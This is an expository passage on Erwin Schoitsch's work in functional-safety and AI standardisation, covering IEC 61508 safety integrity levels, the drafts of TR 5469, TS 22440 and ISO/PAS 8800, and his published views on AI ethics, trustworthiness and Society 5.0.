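Besides his work on IEC 61508, Schoitsch has joined standards committees on cybersecurity, road vehicles and AI. Since 2018 he has also published his views on AI, mostly in conference papers. A recurring problem in both the committee work and the publications is that the methods engineers use to show that a conventional control system is safe work poorly for software that has learned its behaviour from examples.

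### From a national committee to an international standard

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes standards for electrical and electronic technology, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers most other fields. They run a joint committee on information technology, ISO/IEC JTC 1. An engineer normally joins one of these bodies' working groups through a national mirror committee, which follows the same subject, comments on drafts and nominates the country's experts.

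In Austria, the electrotechnical association OVE mirrors the work of the IEC, Austrian Standards International mirrors that of ISO, and the two divide the work of JTC 1. Schoitsch sits on mirror committees at both. In December 2021 he presented *AI in Automotive Standardization* at a meeting of the national committee on AI.

A project result typically takes this route into a standard:

1. The project's standardisation expert compares the result with existing standards and looks for gaps.
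2. The expert takes a gap to the mirror committee, or straight to the international working group if already a member, as a comment or a proposed text.
3. The working group decides what to accept and writes a draft.
4. National committees comment and vote, usually more than once, before ISO or IEC publishes the text.

Schoitsch's part in the early steps of standardization is well documented. In July 2007 he presented *Standardization*, which set out ARC's concerns about standards, to a working group of Artemis, a European initiative on embedded systems. Ten years later he and J. Niehaus published a strategic agenda for standards on cyber-physical systems. His poster on the AIMS5.0 project, *AIMS5.0 Standardization Impact*, followed in Stockholm in September 2025. It is much less clear what the committees did with such input, and no known source traces a clause in a published standard to one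 of his projects.

### IEC 61508 and the safety integrity levels

Schoitsch worked on IEC 61508 from its beginnings in the 1980s, and in March 2023 he was still working on its third edition. The first edition came out in parts between 1998 and 2000, and the IEC published the second on 30 April 2010 (IEC, 2010). IEC standards do not name the people who wrote them, so nobody can separate his contribution from that of the other experts.

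The third edition is nearly finished, but the 2010 edition remains current. Voting on Part 1, which contains the general requirements, closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) still lists both Part 1 and Part 3, on software, as in development. Both drafts already have the year 2026 in their numbers, so they are easy to mistake for published standards.

The standard's best-known idea is the safety integrity level (SIL), and a short calculation shows how it works. Suppose a chemical reactor overheats about once a year, and a protection system then has to shut it down. If the protection fails, the reactor explodes. The operator decides that one such failure in 5,000 years is tolerable. The permitted probability of failure each time the system has to act is the tolerable number of accidents per year divided by the number of demands per year:

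(1 ÷ 5,000) ÷ 1 = 0.0002

| Level | Permitted probability of failure per demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

The shutdown function therefore needs SIL 3. If the reactor overheated only once in ten years, the same target would allow a failure probability of 0.002, and SIL 2 would be enough. These bands apply to functions needed no more than about once a year. For functions that act more often or continuously, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

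Engineers can calculate such a probability only for random hardware failures. The standard addresses design mistakes by prescribing how to specify, write and check the system, with stricter rules at higher levels. It grades the result as "systematic capability", also from 1 to 4. The third edition clarifies the difference between the integrity level a function requires and the capability its developers have achieved. It also adds requirements on regression testing (repeating old tests after each change).

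A learned component is hard to fit into either part of this scheme. When the person detector from the 2026 DECSoS programme misses someone, usually nothing has broken, so hardware failure rates don't help. The design rules depend on engineers being able to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, but no particular part of a trained detector corresponds to "stop when a person is crouching".

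The remaining option is testing. To be 95 per cent confident that the detector misses fewer than 2 in 10,000 of the people it should detect, engineers need about 15,000 independent tests in a row without a miss, because 0.9998 to the power of 15,000 is about 0.05. Engineers can learn little about the night shift from images taken during the day shift, and they may have to start the tests again after retraining the detector.

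The third edition does not solve this. IEC lists a clarification on AI among the changes to the scope of Part 1, but the new material sets requirements only for analysing hazards and risks and otherwise refers readers to outside guidance. It treats security similarly. Engineers must consider attacks when they analyse hazards, but they have to use the IEC 62443 series for protective measures and a separate report, IEC TR 63069, for coordinating safety with security. The new edition therefore only partly provides the joint treatment that Schoitsch had called for.

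### His other committees and the documents on AI

His memberships are best documented for March 2023, and some may have changed since.

| Subject | Committee or standard |
|---|---|
| Functional safety | IEC 61508, under IEC subcommittee SC 65A |
| Industrial cybersecurity | IEC 62443 series |
| Road vehicles: safety, cybersecurity, AI and automated driving | ISO/TC 22/SC 32 |
| Smart manufacturing: safety, security and digital twins (computer models of real equipment) | Groups in IEC, ISO and JTC 1 |
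| AI | ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, working group 3 (trustworthiness) and working group 5 (computational approaches and characteristics) |

In January 2024, ISO and IEC, the parent bodies of SC 42, published TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. It is a technical report, so it provides information for engineers but sets no requirements for products.

The TS 22440 series is meant to go further. Part 1 contains requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. A joint working group writes it, with AI experts from SC 42 and safety experts from SC 65A, according to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal*. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute, describes Part 1 as a companion to existing safety standards, so it would not replace IEC 61508. The series covers three uses of AI:

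- **AI inside a safety function.** A learned detector stops a robot when a person comes near.
- **A conventional safety function around an AI system.** AI steers the robot, and an ordinary light barrier cuts the power when someone crosses it.
- **AI as an engineering tool.** An AI system writes tests for a conventional brake program.

The light barrier is the easiest case because engineers can assess it under IEC 61508 without understanding the AI. It helps only where a simple sensor can detect the danger, which is possible at a factory fence but much harder on a city street.

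In the car industry, ISO already has a specification on AI and safety, ISO/PAS 8800. ISO (2026) registered proposals in February to turn it into a series. These are the latest known steps for the drafts:

| Draft | Latest known step | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800, new Parts 1 and 2 | Proposal registered | 10 February 2026 |
| TS 22440-3 | Comment period on the committee draft closed, according to ISO/IEC | 11 April 2026 |
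| IEC 61508, Parts 1 and 3 | Final voting closed | 13 November 2026 |

No known source names Schoitsch as an author or editor of TR 5469, TS 22440 or ISO/PAS 8800. He belongs to SC 42 and works on SC 65A's main standard, so he may well have commented on the first two, but membership alone does not prove it. In March 2023 he gave two invited talks on AI standards, *High Noon in AI Standardization* in Graz and *AI all-überall* in Vienna. The invitations show that Austrian engineers sought his guidance on the subject.

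### Human control and standards that do not fit

Schoitsch has set out most of his views on AI at the Interdisciplinary Information Management Talks (IDIMT), a yearly conference. He reuses long passages from one paper to the next, so repeated claims are often the same argument reprinted, and the small changes between versions are more informative.

Schoitsch made his central argument in *Smart Systems Everywhere* in 2018. Autonomous systems make decisions using methods such as neural networks, he wrote, and engineers either cannot predict how safe, secure and resilient the results will be or have difficulty proving it. He called this a major obstacle to fully autonomous systems without human control. However, he saw a big difference between using such systems in mines, railways or factories, where operators have training or the surroundings are orderly, and using them on roads or in homes,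 where the general public sets the requirements.

He concluded that existing standards and certification procedures "do not fit" and that the field had to rethink them. His best example is ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, which grades a hazard partly by "controllability", or how well the driver could still prevent the accident. If the power steering fails gently, for instance, most drivers can hold the car in its lane, so the hazard gets a lower grade. Schoitsch pointed out that this factor loses its meaning when nobody is driving. Engineers can still use the standard by assuming that no one will intervene, but then controllability no longer separates mild hazards from severe ones.

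He also saw that cautious behaviour can itself create danger. He cited a warning from a British study that a robber could stop an autonomous car by stepping in front of it, whereas a human driver might drive on to escape. The stop would count as a success in an analysis that covered only accidental failures.

A year later Hälker-Küsters and Schoitsch repeated in *ERCIM News* that self-learning systems may behave unpredictably and that standards and certification have to evolve. They added that the amount of testing should depend on how critical the application is.

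This assumes that standards bodies can produce rules that work for AI. *No safe AI standardization in sight at present* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2025) investigated TR 5469 and, judging by its title, concluded that standards bodies had not done so. If that is right, seven years of rethinking had not yet produced a standard that manufacturers could rely on.

Schoitsch is not known to have replied. The closest thing to an answer came a month before the paper, when Kindermann (2025), an engineer involved in TS 22440, conceded much of the point in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a message to a system safety mailing list. He thought that anyone who used AI in a safety function today would have to explain why they had taken the risk, but he could imagine a time when engineers would have to explain why they had not used AI that would have prevented an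 accident. The group was therefore moving towards asking AI developers for the discipline that safety engineers already expect, including managed requirements, controlled versions and solid proof that the concept is valid.

The objection is strong against using TR 5469 as a basis for certification, because the report contains no requirements. It is weaker against the whole effort, because TS 22440-1 is supposed to supply them. Even so, an engineer can manage requirements and versions well and still not know whether 15,000 test images resemble conditions in the factory. Schoitsch was right in 2018 that the old procedures did not fit, but it is not yet clear whether new ones can support the higher integrity levels.

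### Liability and machine ethics

In 2018, Schoitsch expected liability for fully autonomous cars to pass from the driver to the manufacturer, and the driving licence to become a licence for the vehicle. He noted that insurers were already discussing this. He was less sure what a car should do when every option harms someone, and listed three ideas: copying the average human driver, fixing in advance whom to protect, and making the programmer liable. He wrote that each has drawbacks, and he did not choose between them.

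In the July 2020 issue of *ERCIM News*, Schoitsch widened the subject from cars to three kinds of system. Vehicles and robots may face situations in which every choice does harm. Systems that help courts, public offices or employers make decisions may treat people unfairly. Other systems can influence elections by spreading information that nobody can prove true or false. He argued that conventional methods cannot easily counter these risks. Engineers could analyse older, predictable algorithms, but in his view learned decisions are neither explainable nor based on fair training data.

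He used Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, fictional rules from 1942 that forbid a robot to harm people, to test whether fixed ethical rules work. In 2018 and 2020 he argued that such laws cannot guarantee safety in every foreseeable situation. A surgical robot has to accept some risk of harm in order to help, and an army may build a robot to do harm. The laws also depend on who counts as human, and he noted that people committing genocide have denied that their victims were human. He concluded that one has to look at the humans behind the machines.

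He had also seen the difficulty in committee work. When SC 42 and SC 41, its sister committee on the internet of things, discussed trustworthiness, participants found that even the definition of individual human rights differs between cultures and legal systems. This weakens his own side's case, because an international standard on ethics needs some agreement on what it protects. He suggested that it might make sense to start with "easier" issues within one's own culture. This is practical, but it does not settle what a manufacturer should do when it sells the same system worldwide.

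Much else in these papers is a summary of other people's positions. In *Beyond Smart Systems* (2019), Schoitsch went through the 20 rules for automated driving that a German government commission drew up in 2017. They forbid programmers to choose between victims by age or sex, and they move accountability from the motorist towards manufacturers, operators and public authorities. Schoitsch clearly thought the rules useful, but he did not defend them one by one. He treated his quotations from the engineering association IEEE and the European Commission's expert group on AI in the same way.

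In October 2022, Kapitsaki and Schoitsch wrote in *ERCIM News* that developers now have to apply ethical design at every step of building software. European research programmes had begun to ask for an ethical adviser in projects, and Schoitsch had taken on that role in AI4CSM, ADEX and two other projects.

### Trustworthiness and "Society 5.0"

Schoitsch most often uses the word "trustworthiness" to describe what AI should achieve. In *Towards a Resilient Society* (2020), he took the definition from a JTC 1 advisory group, which defined it as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a way that others can verify. The group's examples included safety, security, privacy, transparency and accountability. He explained that the term is broader than dependability because it includes the interests of people other than the engineers. In *Trustworthy Smart Autonomous Systems-of-Systems* (2021),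 he added "societal and ethical properties" to the list. The addition fits his other writing but makes the definition harder to apply, because it is far less clear how anyone would verify an ethical property than how a laboratory would measure a system's failure rate.

His examples of untrustworthy AI are weaker than the argument they support. In 2020 he mentioned a public employment service's algorithm that had passed over older women, and court and police systems that had made racist decisions. He gave newsletters as his source.

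He has also written repeatedly about "Society 5.0", a Japanese government strategy to use AI, robots and connected devices against social problems such as an ageing population. In 2019 he found it morally attractive but doubted that it would suit societies with other cultures and economies, and he warned that criminals or governments could turn the technology against citizens. He wrote that digitalisation might endanger democracy and freedoms that people had fought for over more than 200 years. In 2020 he added that privacy and personal independence matter less in the Japanese plan than in Europe. The 2021 paper accepts Society 5.0 as a possible goal, provided it takes account of the risks and regional customs.

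Schoitsch ended each of his IDIMT papers from 2018 to 2020 with a call for careful European and international legislation and a warning that politicians sometimes use security threats to justify more surveillance. He left both out of the 2021 conclusion, but still warned that people could use the technology against citizens. As in 2020, he closed by asking whether the new technologies will lead to "well-being for all".

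Schoitsch's tone was more confident by 2024. In the abstract of his IDIMT keynote, *Smart and Autonomous Systems Meeting Sustainability Challenges*, he presented the European Green Deal and European "sovereignty" in key industries as Europe's modifications of Society 5.0. He called smart technologies a chance to shape the future for the better, adding in brackets "but no chance without risk". No later statement of his own views on AI is known.
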